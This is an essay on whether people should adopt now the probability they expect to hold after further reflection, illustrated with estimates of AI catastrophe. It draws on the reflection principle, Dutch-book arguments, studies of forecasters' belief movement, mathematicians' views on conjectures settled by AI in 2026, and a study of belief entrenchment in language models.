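A limited memory can explain why someone's probability swings from day to day. Suppose you would give AI catastrophe a 10% probability before considering any arguments, and you know eight arguments. Four each double the odds and four each halve them, so considering all eight leaves you at 10%. If you remember a random three each day, you will be at about 5% or 18% on six days out of seven. You will be at about 47% on one day in fourteen, and at just over 1% on another one in fourteen.

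On a day when your number is 47%, you can be fairly sure it will be lower tomorrow. If you have kept a record of your earlier numbers, this forecast takes little effort and is worth acting on. Carlsmith wonders whether the average of such estimates over time still has to follow the Bayesian rules. In this example, your daily numbers average about 13.5%, not 10%, because the high days raise the average more than the low days reduce it. Averaging the record would therefore remove most of the swings but leave your estimate too high. Writing down all eight arguments and considering them together would solve the problem, as long as you can tell which of them overlap.

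### The potato president

All these cases assume that the reasoner has some expectation about their later credence. Carlsmith imagines a dialogue in which the reasoner has none. Someone demands to know the probability that the next president will be an ordinary potato. The other person says it is very low and, when pressed for a number, offers one in 10⁵⁰. The questioner ridicules this, so the other person changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. The questioner then points out that the number has risen more than a billionfold, which a good Bayesian should have thought less than one-in-a-billion likely.

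The arithmetic is right, but Carlsmith thinks it is the wrong way to understand what happened. The person never had a probability distribution over their future estimates, covering every thought they might have next and everything the questioner might say. They made up the first number because someone insisted on one. Ville's bound applies to a person's expectations about their later credences, so it doesn't apply to this person, who had none.

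Carlsmith considers debates about the rough probability of AI catastrophe worthwhile and very different from this one, but they can have the same problem. Someone who gives a journalist a p(doom) of 5%, having never been asked before, may have no view about what they would say after a month of thought. In that case, they have no expected later credence to compare with the 5%, so their anticipated update is undefined rather than zero. If the journalist then asks where they think they would end up and they answer 15%, that expectation conflicts with their 5%, and they have to decide how much to trust it.

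## When should you adopt now what you expect to believe after reflection?

Someone who says 5%, but expects a month of thought to take them to 15%, could defend the 5% by saying that they don't trust the person they will be in a month. Philosophers have argued about this defence since 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person always trusts their later credences. He called the rule Reflection, though it covers every change of credence, whether or not it comes from reflecting:

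P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

On the supposition that you will later give A a credence of r, you should give it r now. If you are sure you will be at 15% in a month, you should be at 15% today. The *reflection principle* implies the martingale property, but it is stricter. Suppose a forecaster at 10% expects to end up at either 0% or 20%, with equal chances. She knows she overreacts, and thinks the right numbers in those two cases would be 5% and 15%. Her average is fine, but she violates the principle, because she wouldn't accept her own 20%. (By the Self-Trust theorem, logical inductors eventually satisfy a slightly softened version.)

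### A bet against people who distrust themselves

Van Fraassen's argument for the principle is a Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster sees an even chance that a month of thought will take her to 25% on an AI catastrophe by 2060. She doesn't trust that number, though, and on the supposition that she reaches it, she now gives catastrophe only 10%. A bookmaker can offer her three deals:

- Today he pays her $10 for a ticket that obliges her to pay $100 if the catastrophe happens. If she isn't at 25% in a month, they cancel the deal and she returns the $10.
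- Today they also bet $7.50 at even odds on where she will be. He wins if she isn't at 25%.
- If she is at 25% in a month, he sells the ticket back to her for $25.

Each deal looks fair to her when he offers it. If she reaches 25%, he makes $15 on the ticket and loses $7.50 on the side bet. If she doesn't, he wins the side bet. She loses $7.50 either way.

The same bets work against people who are obviously right to distrust their future beliefs. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses David Christensen's example of a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you will take LSQ tomorrow, by the reflection principle you should be 99% confident today that you will be able to fly.

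Christensen concluded that losing money on bets made at different times doesn't show irrationality, since a bookmaker can also profit from two people who disagree, even if neither is inconsistent. Skyrms (1993) replied that the test of coherence applies to a person's whole strategy for changing beliefs, not just to a pair of credences held on different days. Briggs agrees that a person's earlier and later beliefs should fit together better than those of two strangers, since otherwise nobody could plan.

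For the drug case, Briggs argues that these bets exploit *self-doubt* rather than incoherence. It is incoherent to believe both that it will rain and that it won't, but not merely to suspect yourself of holding both beliefs, and you may have good evidence for that suspicion. Similarly, the forecaster who distrusts her future 25% may know something about how she thinks. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) reaches a similar verdict by questioning the argument's assumptions that people are infallible in certain ways. Without those assumptions, someone who violates the reflection principle doesn't face a sure loss if she obeys the laws of probability and updates by conditioning, but someone who updates in any other way still does.

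Van Fraassen (1995) later defended a more general version of his view without relying on bets. Many of his critics had used examples like Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would disturb his judgment.

### Learning without a piece of evidence

The usual proof of the martingale property assumes that you learn some evidence E, but a month of thought may not provide any. Van Fraassen's formula includes your later credence but not how you reached it, so it applies equally whether you read a report or only thought. The statistician Michael Goldstein had argued in 1983 for the averaged version, in which your current credence equals your expected later credence, and Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey built it into a broader theory of learning.

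Jeffrey called his position *radical probabilism*. Suppose you glimpse a cloth in dim light and become 80% sure that it is red. You probably can't name any fact, learned with certainty, that supports exactly 80%. Jeffrey thought you could still be rational, and he gave a rule for adjusting your other credences:

P_new(B) = 0.8 × P(B | red) + 0.2 × P(B | not red)

If you are 80% confident that a cloth is red, and half of red cloths but only a tenth of other cloths come from a certain shop, your credence that this cloth came from that shop should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

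Jeffrey also allowed changes that follow no such rule. Abram Demski, who showed how a troll can mislead a mathematician, defends this. He points out that the betting argument for conditioning assumes a bookmaker who knows in advance how the person will respond to each observation. Someone who hasn't yet thought a question through has no settled response for the bookmaker to know, so the argument doesn't apply to them. But a bookmaker can still exploit any gap between their current credence and the credence they expect to end up with. So Demski drops the requirement to update by conditioning but keeps the martingale property. He regards logical induction as a detailed version of Jeffrey's view, radical probabilism, and says he can't imagine being very interested in that view without logical uncertainty.

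A radical probabilist doesn't have to trust every later credence. Demski gives the example of a psychedelic pill that would rearrange someone's beliefs. That person can distrust what they would believe after taking the pill and still trust what their own thinking would have led them to believe. Similarly, a logical inductor comes to trust the prices its algorithm would produce, but not whatever its computer displays after a cosmic ray corrupts the calculation.

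When a reader asked how this restriction followed from the axioms, Demski acknowledged that it doesn't but called it the sensible way to interpret them. An inductor's later prices can at least be compared with a precise algorithm, whereas people have no such description of their own thinking. They therefore can't prove that a month of reading essays on AI risk would continue their reasoning rather than disrupt it.

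Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% but expects a month of reflection to raise it to 15% should move to 15% now if they regard that reflection as learning. If they stay at 5%, they should be able to say what they think will go wrong in their reflection. It would be circular to settle whether the reflection counts as learning by defining learning as any change that satisfies the martingale property, which requires today's probability to equal the expected later one.

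### Spaghetti, a magician and a month-long retreat

Many things, such as forgetting, can make your later belief a poor guide to what you should believe now. William Talbott imagined a diner who is eating spaghetti and knows that she will later forget what she ate. She will remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten, so her later credence that she ate it tonight will be 10%. She shouldn't adopt that credence now, while she can see the spaghetti on her plate.

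In Patrick Maher's example, your friend Persi is a magician, and you are 90% sure that he knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guessed correctly. So you should now be 95% confident in heads, supposing that he will make you certain of it.

According to Spohn (2023), it is now well known that the reflection principle holds only under restrictions. Briggs gives one such restriction: you should follow it if you are certain that you will condition on your evidence and that this evidence will be true. Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so Briggs also gives a formula for everyone else:

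P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r − D

D is how far you expect r to exceed the credence that your evidence will really support. For Persi, r is 100% and D is 5 points. For LSQ, r is 99% and D is nearly as large, because the drug would make you confident whether or not you could fly. The formula follows from the laws of probability alone, so you can't use it to work out how reliable you will be. It is useful because applying it requires you to estimate that separately.

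Suppose someone at 5% is about to spend a month at a retreat with people who are very worried about AI, and is sure she will come back at 40%. If she thinks being around them would bring anyone to 40%, however weak the arguments were, then D is 35 points and she should stay at 5%. But suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the arguments will justify 40%, and a 50% chance that they will justify only 5% and she will reach 40% because of the people around her. Her credence should then be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%, and she should adopt it before the retreat.

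Motivated reasoning can also push an estimate down. An employee of an AI company who expects to talk himself down from 5% to 1%, because the higher number makes his job uncomfortable, has no reason to adopt 1% now. Fatigue may instead make someone's answers erratic without pushing them up or down overall. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe a "Rational Joe" who expects to overestimate the strength of his evidence as much as he underestimates it. The average of the credences he expects to have later is still a good guide, even if a single answer given when tired is not.

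Briggs thinks some people who expect to change their minds should do so now. Luc Bovens imagined a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. Briggs thinks she should lower her credence now rather than wait for the contrary evidence, as long as she expects that evidence to be sound and expects to respond to it well. The same would apply to someone who has just found a striking new argument that AI catastrophe is more or less likely, and who knows that such arguments seldom survive three months of scrutiny.

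### When the evidence gets worse

A person's evidence can also get worse without any forgetting. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) imagines that you spend a week building an exact working copy of your brain in a vat. On Monday you are confident that you are an ordinary person. On Friday you switch the copy on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. On many accounts, your evidence no longer favours being the person over being the brain. If you had to match your credence to that evidence, your confidence that you are the person would drop to about 50%.

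Schwarz argues that you should remain confident. You knew on Monday that you would switch on a copy, and this didn't make you doubt that you were an ordinary person. His principle is roughly that you shouldn't revise a belief in response to news you knew was coming. Following the evidence would also cost you money. If you copied your whole body, you might pay 90 cents on Monday for a ticket worth $1 if you ever went to school. By Saturday you would be unsure whether you were the new copy and would sell the ticket back for 60 cents, losing 30 cents.

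You could even use copies to deceive yourself. Suppose you find a lump in your neck and fear it is cancer. You could have someone make a hundred copies of you, identical except that all their lumps are harmless. If you then matched your credence to your evidence, you would become confident that you were one of the copies and that your lump was harmless.

The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that what someone should rationally believe depends only on their present mental state, so earlier beliefs don't matter directly. Schwarz replies that if you watch somebody put two apples into an empty box and take one out, you should think one is left, but to reach that answer you have to remember that there were two. He accepts that people, unlike ideal reasoners, can sensibly forget some things because their memory is limited.

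A forecaster's evidence can deteriorate in more ordinary ways. Suppose she spends a weekend on a technical argument for AI catastrophe, finds an error in it and lowers her probability from 10% to 5%. She expects that in a year she will remember the argument but not the error, and will have drifted back to 10%. This gives her no reason to return to 10% now, but she should write down the error. Even writing only "5%, after checking the argument" would help, because a carefully formed belief is some evidence that the person who formed it had good reasons.

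### Credences held halfway through

The philosopher Julia Staffel offers a different defence of holding a probability you expect to change. She distinguishes *terminal* attitudes, which conclude a piece of reasoning, from *transitional* attitudes, which people form along the way. Someone reading a detective novel may be fairly confident by chapter six that the butler did it, without having put all the clues together. Staffel holds that such provisional credences have a different role from conclusions and are subject to different norms. A conclusion should fit all the person's evidence, and they can normally act on it, whereas a provisional credence may fit only the evidence they have worked through.

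The person with eight arguments about AI, who could be at 47% after considering only three, might use this defence. If 47% is a record of progress so far, it needn't match the 10% that all eight would support. Staffel also thinks a conclusion can become provisional again. If you learn you were exhausted when you reached it, you may no longer be entitled to treat the question as settled, even if your reasoning was good.

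One objection is that people often have to act before they finish thinking. A government deciding whether to restrict AI research can't wait for philosophers to agree about whether advanced systems would seek power. The probability it acts on will have practical consequences even if it is provisional. Another difficulty is that some questions may never get a final answer. If every p(doom) is provisional, people could always excuse a foreseeable drift in theirs by saying that they hadn't finished thinking.

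The person who has considered three arguments can record 47% as a running total. But if they know that most of the five remaining arguments favor a lower probability of catastrophe, their best guess should already be below 47%. The running total can change predictably without any mistake on their part, but the best guess can't unless they expect their later thinking to go wrong. Staffel's distinction explains why someone may record a number they expect to revise, but it gives them no reason to bet on that number. They should use their best guess when making decisions or when a journalist asks for their p(doom).

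### Fear at close range

Joe Carlsmith once put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems are built. But when he imagined facing a machine that was far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would justify, so he concluded that his 5% was too low.

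This argument relied on the credence Carlsmith expected to hold later. He generally trusts that later credence, because his later self will have more data and because he thinks being close to something can make its meaning clearer. He writes that a journalist may have the accurate number of casualties in a war, but that he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty is.

Having more data is an ordinary reason to trust the later self. It is harder to say whether to trust a later self who has seen only what the earlier one expected. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a forecaster thinks that a coming model will probably be alarmingly capable, and he gives a 20% probability of catastrophe if it is. When the model turns out to be as capable as he imagined, he jumps to 50%. His 20% was already supposed to account for that capability, so by Schwarz's principle about expected news, he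 should stay at 20% unless he has noticed something he hadn't imagined. If Carlsmith is right about closeness, the forecaster's mistake was the original 20%, which he gave without grasping what he was supposing.

Carlsmith doesn't think you should always adopt the estimate you expect to hold later. Someone with a flying phobia knows that once aboard they will think a crash much more likely, and he says they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. The passenger's fear rises just as much on planes that land safely, so it carries no information about a crash. In Briggs's formula, D cancels the whole rise. The passenger can also check their estimate against crash statistics. Nobody has a comparable record of how frightened people become around advanced AI systems that turn out to be harmless or harmful.

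Carlsmith describes reading a paper in which 25 AI agents lived in a small simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt himself become more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation, although a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he hadn't doubted it. Carlsmith treats this as a failure to take in the prediction when he first heard it. It could also show that his instincts respond to a vivid picture even when he learns nothing new from it, in which case he should trust them less when he sees something up close.

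Carlsmith thinks forecasters should treat the calm they might feel later the same way they treat the fear. If they would raise their credence now because they expect to be frightened, they can't dismiss possible reassurance as complacency. Suppose someone at 10% thinks that seeing very advanced AI up close will move them to either 30% or 4%, with equal chances. The average is 17%. If they accept the 30% but replace the 4% with their present 10%, they get 20%, and the extra three points come only from ignoring the possible drop to 4%.

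The argument for trusting the earlier, cooler judgment is that seeing AI up close may distort both fear and calm. People can fear a danger because it is vivid rather than because it is likely, and frightened colleagues can add to that fear. Calm can come from habit. Carlsmith observes that people quickly get used to new abilities, and that a machine doing something once alarming may seem harmless because the viewer is sitting in the same old apartment with the same back pain. Someone at a distance can set out the arguments without either pressure, but may leave out whatever they find hard to imagine.

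A forecaster can treat fear and calm alike and still correct for them by different amounts. If they think the 30% would be ten points too high because of alarm, and the 4% two points too low because of habit, the corrected figures are 20% and 6%, and the credence to adopt now is 13%. But they need a reason for each correction other than disliking the answer. Before they know whether a later number will be higher or lower, they can write down which conditions would make them distrust it, such as exhaustion, a financial stake or a room full of people who already agree.

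## Do probabilities drift when people or language models think longer?

A forecaster has to know how further thinking usually changes a probability to correct for it in advance. Psychologists have studied how people's answers change when they consider a question again or in more detail, and economists have tracked forecasters' probabilities for years. Researchers can also test language models, which can reason about a question at length without receiving new information.

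### Asking the same person twice

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked everyone for a second, different guess, some straight away and the rest three weeks later. The second guesses were less accurate than the first, but the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either.

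The average of two different guesses always has a smaller squared error than the two guesses have on average. Suppose the true figure is 30%, and someone guesses 20% and then 50%. The squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250, but the average guess of 35% has a squared error of only 25. The average can still be worse than the first guess alone, as it would be here if the first guess had been 29%. Vul and Pashler's result is informative because the average did beat the first guess, so the errors in the two guesses must have been partly independent, as if each guess were a separate sample from what the person knew. Guessing again immediately gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking a second person, and guessing again after three weeks gave about a third.

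In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested a way to make second guesses more useful. They had about a hundred students guess the dates of historical events. Half the students then just answered again. The others had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether those reasons suggested it was too early or too late, and then give a new answer. Averaging the two answers improved accuracy by about 4% for these students and by less than 1% for those who only repeated the task. Averaging a student's answer with another person's improved it by about 7%.

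Neither experiment found that more thought raises or lowers people's answers overall. If p(doom) estimates behave like these guesses, someone who gives an unusually high one can predict that their next will be lower, just as the forecaster who remembers only three of eight arguments each day could. The results also suggest averaging a new answer with the old one instead of replacing the old one, at least when the new answer is only another attempt at the same question. But someone who has since found an error in their first calculation has no reason to keep giving that calculation half the weight.

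### Listing the ways something could happen

Some kinds of thinking move probabilities in a predictable direction. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students about a person chosen at random from everyone who had died in the United States in the previous year. One group put the probability that the person had died of a natural cause at 58% on average. Another group estimated the probabilities of heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes separately, and these added up to 73%.

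Both groups were judging the same set of deaths. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people judge how likely a description is by how much support for it comes to mind, and that a general description such as "natural causes" doesn't bring every specific cause to mind. Listing the causes, which they called *unpacking*, reminds people of what they already know.

A person who considers engineered pandemics, wars and AI takeover separately would therefore probably end up with a higher p(doom) than a person who considers "AI catastrophe" as a whole. The second person can foresee this increase, but that alone isn't enough reason to raise their number now, because a more detailed analysis can also make an estimate less accurate. The students' estimates for *unnatural* causes rose too, from 32% to 53%, when they considered accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, even though more than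 90% of the deaths had natural causes. Unpacking made these estimates less accurate, although it had improved the estimates for natural causes. Anyone who knew about the effect could have predicted both increases, but they would have needed the death statistics to tell which one was an improvement.

The unpacked estimates for all causes add up to 126%, so at least some of them must be too high. If we scale them down to add up to 100%, natural causes get 73/126, or 58%, which is what the students said without unpacking. The match is so close partly by luck, but it illustrates why someone who lists ways AI could cause a catastrophe should also list, in as much detail, ways things could go well. Otherwise their probability will depend on which list they wrote.

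Unpacking can also lower a probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people gave lower estimates when the listed examples were unusual. A forecaster who unpacks "AI catastrophe" into three far-fetched stories may feel reassured despite having learned little about the more likely ways it could happen.

### Forecasters who change their minds too much

Experiments like these compare two answers, but economists have also studied long histories of changing probabilities. They use the rule that a Bayesian's expected movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in probability, equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, illustrate the rule with someone watching two coin tosses. The credence that both will land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands heads, the credence rises to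 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the credence falls to zero, for a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty in a credence of 25% (0.25 × 0.75).

They show what the test measures by looking at a single change, from a credence p to a new credence p′. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is:

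(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The right-hand side is positive when a credence moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. Someone whose credences move too much therefore tends to drift towards 50%, and someone whose credences move too little tends to drift towards certainty. A rise from 5% to 15% adds (0.1 − 1) × (0.05 − 0.15) = 0.09 of excess movement. One such rise doesn't prove that someone moves too much, because a Bayesian's credence should sometimes rise from 5%, but across many questions the rises and falls should cancel out.

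Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who gave probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers could revise their forecasts whenever they liked, and they made 593,218 in total. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and nearly two-thirds of the volunteers moved their probabilities too much. This habit also seems stable. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of the year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

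Careless reporting could produce some of this excess, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that typical errors would have to be about 13 percentage points, for credences near 50%, to explain all of it. They find errors that large implausible.

The volunteers were following the news, so we can't tell from the result what thinking does without new evidence. They may have overreacted to news or given too little weight to their earlier beliefs. Either mistake leads to excess movement in Augenblick and Rabin's model. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A month of reading about AI risk mostly provides weak signals, such as another analogy or objection. People may also overreact to their own passing thoughts, which would make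 their p(doom) swing too much, but that is a guess because those studies were about signals from outside.

Betting markets did better than the volunteers, perhaps because one person's overreaction cancels out another's. On the Betfair exchange, the odds on nearly 300,000 sports events moved 4.6% more than they should have. When Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades, the excess fell to 1.2%.

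Computer forecasts can also fail the test. The baseball website Fangraphs calculates a team's chance of winning from how often teams won in similar situations, and its probabilities moved about 7% too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that it may ignore the history of a game. If a 2–0 lead has always led to a win but a 2–1 lead has led to a win only 75% of the time, a program that uses only the current score will drop from 100% to 75% when the other team scores, even though a team that had been 2–0 up was certain to win. The program can still be well calibrated, since teams that are 2–1 up do win 75% of the time. So good calibration doesn't guarantee that a forecaster revises probabilities sensibly.

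The movement test can miss updates that a forecaster anticipates. Because 2p − 1 is zero when p is 50%, a forecaster who always started at 50% and always went to 75% would pass. Augenblick and Rabin also simulated people who started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, and then responded perfectly to the evidence. With a hundred such histories, the movement test rejected them about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would reject a perfect Bayesian. Testing whether the average change was zero caught them 52% of the time with a hundred histories, but only 11% of the time with ten. These simulated people are the most similar to someone who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance while expecting sound reasoning to raise it to 15%. Detecting such a person requires checking the average change, and even that will usually fail with only a handful of questions.

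### Unproved conjectures

Mathematics avoids most of the trouble with news. Nobody has to wait for an event in the outside world to learn whether a conjecture is true, so when mathematicians as a group change their minds about one, it is nearly always because somebody thought of something. (An individual mathematician also learns from what colleagues believe.)

The best-known record of such opinions concerns P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists think they can't, which is written P ≠ NP. William Gasarch polled researchers about this three times. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, by Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, reports that the share who believed P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019.

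Among respondents who chose a side, the share who thought P ≠ NP showed no clear trend. It was 87% in 2002, 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. The overall figures appear to show a steady shift over those seventeen years, but they also depend on how many people said they didn't know. In 2002, 22 of the 100 respondents gave that answer. Nobody did in 2019, when Gasarch used an online form that encouraged a plain yes or no. The polls also had different respondents each time, and they recorded which side people chose, not how confident they were. If every researcher were 60% confident that P ≠ NP, the poll would show 100% support for it.

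Ryan Williams put the probability that P = NP at 20%. A 2018 post on the blog Computational Complexity called this "nearly 20% too high", although both writers knew the same theorems. According to a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, Williams regarded his figures as "nothing too rigorous" and thought the ranking of different problems mattered more.

Gasarch also asked when researchers would settle the question. In 2002, 62% expected an answer by 2100. That fell to 53% in 2012 and rose to 66% in 2019, although Gasarch saw little or no progress between the last two polls. Lance Fortnow joked in reply that he would "always say 50 years in the future". A timeline can move predictably like this without being inconsistent. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a solution every year, so the average wait is always 50 years. Each year, there is a 98% chance that nobody finds a solution, which moves the expected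 date back by one year, and a 2% chance that somebody does, which brings it forward by 49 years. The expected change is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 49 = 0. Somebody whose AI timelines slip by a year every year may be reasoning just as consistently.

Gasarch also asked respondents to imagine three eminent researchers telling them that someone has settled P versus NP, but not which way. Of the 89 believers in P ≠ NP who answered, 17 said they would then bet on P = NP. Gasarch was surprised that so few would switch. Many researchers think that a proof of P ≠ NP is very far off, whereas a clever algorithm showing that P = NP could appear any day. Suppose you are 95% confident that P ≠ NP, but think that a solution this year is ten times as likely if P = NP. The announcement should then lower your confidence to about 66%. News that someone has settled a question can therefore be evidence about the answer.

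### The conjectures AI settled in 2026

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled a large number of famous conjectures, which made it possible to compare what mathematicians had believed with the answers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, recalls earlier opinion on several of the results that OpenAI released in October:

- The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, slightly improving on a standard approximation is as hard as any problem in NP. Many researchers doubted it, although Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, never did. It is true.
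- Researchers had long conjectured that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. Nobody seriously doubted this, and it is true.
- The unitary synthesis problem asks whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation quickly if it could consult the right table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. Most of those working on it expected the answer to be no. It is yes.

An even bigger upset followed in November, when OpenAI proved that the best possible method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n to the power 9/4 steps. The usual method takes about n³. The exponent for the best method, called ω, had been known only to be at least 2, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that colleagues had often expressed "extreme confidence" that it was exactly 2.

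Aaronson had been sceptical of that confidence for decades. He had no strong argument that ω was above 2, but he had noticed that there was none for 2 either. His colleagues could have noticed the same thing without any new mathematics, and it should have made them less sure. His doubt turned out to be right, but one case doesn't prove that such doubts are generally right. The same kind of doubt would have misled someone about the Unique Games Conjecture.

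We can't tell from any of these recollections whether opinion had been drifting towards the right answers. We would need probabilities that the same people gave at different times, before anyone knew the result, and hardly anyone wrote such numbers down. Pak (2020), in *What if they are all wrong?*, observes that mathematicians keep announcing beliefs about unproved claims, "inadvertently revealing our experience, intuition and biases". They seldom attach a probability that anyone could check later.

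Even a clear drift towards the truth wouldn't be an anticipated update. Good reasoning should move credences towards the truth without changing their average in a predictable direction. Suppose some mathematicians assign 80% credence to each of 100 conjectures, and 80 of the conjectures are true. After ten years of thought, their credences average 90% for the true conjectures and 40% for the false ones. The overall average is still 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, so the mathematicians had no reason to expect any particular credence to rise or fall on average.

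Successive theorems can also look like drift. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that between 4 and 7 colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Gasarch (2026) recounts in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to 5 in 2018 and that OpenAI has now raised it to 6. A proved lower limit can never go down, so everyone could foresee that any change would be upward. That gave nobody a reason to raise their estimate of the true number in advance, because somebody might instead have found a way to colour the plane with fewer than 7 colours.

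The settled conjectures aren't a random sample, either. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372. If false conjectures are easier or harder to settle than true ones, mathematicians' record on those 372 could differ from their record on the rest. Anyone using the 2026 results to judge how reliable expert opinion is, in mathematics or elsewhere, has to allow for this. The 3 a.m. question raises the same difficulty.

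Mathematicians were more consistently wrong about *when* the answers would come. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, looks back at three of his own guesses about when the Unique Games Conjecture would be proved. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, in 2016 he expected one by 2026, and in January 2026 he expected to wait another 10 to 20 years. The proof came out in October 2026, so his first guess was much too early, his second was right, and his third was too late. No single correction would have fixed all three.

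Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one October result, a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction", in a reaction collected in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). About six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic settled the full hypothesis using internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that researchers had considered this a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, and that he now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP isn't far off. He had good evidence for changing his mind, because he had just watched machines prove things he never expected to be much easier than P ≠ NP.

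### Language models that reason in steps

Researchers who want to study pure reflection have an advantage with language models, because they can prevent a model from looking anything up. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, asked models to reason step by step about a question and recorded how the probability of a given answer changed along the way. They then fitted a straight line:

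change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a Bayesian. Suppose M is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05. Then, on average, a belief of 50% doesn't change, one of 80% rises by 3 percentage points, and one of 20% falls by 3. The model's probabilities move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*.

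The researchers tested six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (V3 and R1) and two versions of Meta's Llama 4 (Maverick and Scout). The questions came from three domains. The forecasting questions came from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket and were about events after the models' training data ended. The questions of value came from posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In the third domain, the models read a scientific paper's abstract and reviews and decided whether a conference should accept it.

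Each model worked under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to be critical of its own first opinion, and instructions to argue only for what it already believed. Across six models, three domains and these three conditions, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations. The three exceptions were all in paper review, with models told to argue only for their existing belief.

The average slope was 0.037 in forecasting and 0.103 on ChangeMyView. For paper review, He and colleagues report 0.086, but their individual results give that average only if the three negative slopes are counted as positive. With the signs kept, the average is about 0.057. Each slope describes a single step of reasoning, so even with a small slope, the changes can add up over several steps. If M is 0.1 and the constant is −0.05, a belief that starts at 80% passes 98% after five steps.

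Telling the models to be critical of their own opinions hardly helped. The average slope was 0.072 with those instructions, 0.075 with none, and 0.082 when the models had to defend their beliefs. He and colleagues also had two copies of each model debate each other. In forecasting, none of the debate slopes differed significantly from zero, and 12 of the 18 were negative. In paper review, however, all 18 were positive, averaging about 0.14. He and colleagues conclude from a regression across all the domains that debate reduces entrenchment, but these results suggest the benefit depends on the subject.

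### Is a positive slope a mistake?

A model could have a positive slope simply because its first answers were too cautious. If it starts at 60% on questions where its own knowledge supports 80%, and at 40% where its knowledge supports 20%, good reasoning will move its probabilities further from 50% and make them more accurate. The update is still predictable, but the error is in the first answers, and starting with more extreme probabilities would correct it.

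We have to compare the probabilities with what happened to tell which explanation fits. He and his colleagues used the average squared error, known as the Brier score, on which someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In forecasting, combinations of models and instructions with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line, a slope of zero went with a score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 with a score worse than 0.25. So the models with the strongest drift weren't just correcting overly cautious first estimates.

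He and colleagues say this shows that entrenchment causes the loss of accuracy, but a correlation between settings can't establish that, even after allowing for differences between models and instructions. A model that understands a question badly might both stay close to its first answer and forecast poorly. They found no such link in paper review, where the right answer is whatever the conference decided, and they suspect those decisions are too inconsistent to serve as a standard. On average, the models' reasoning still moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth, despite its bias towards the starting point.

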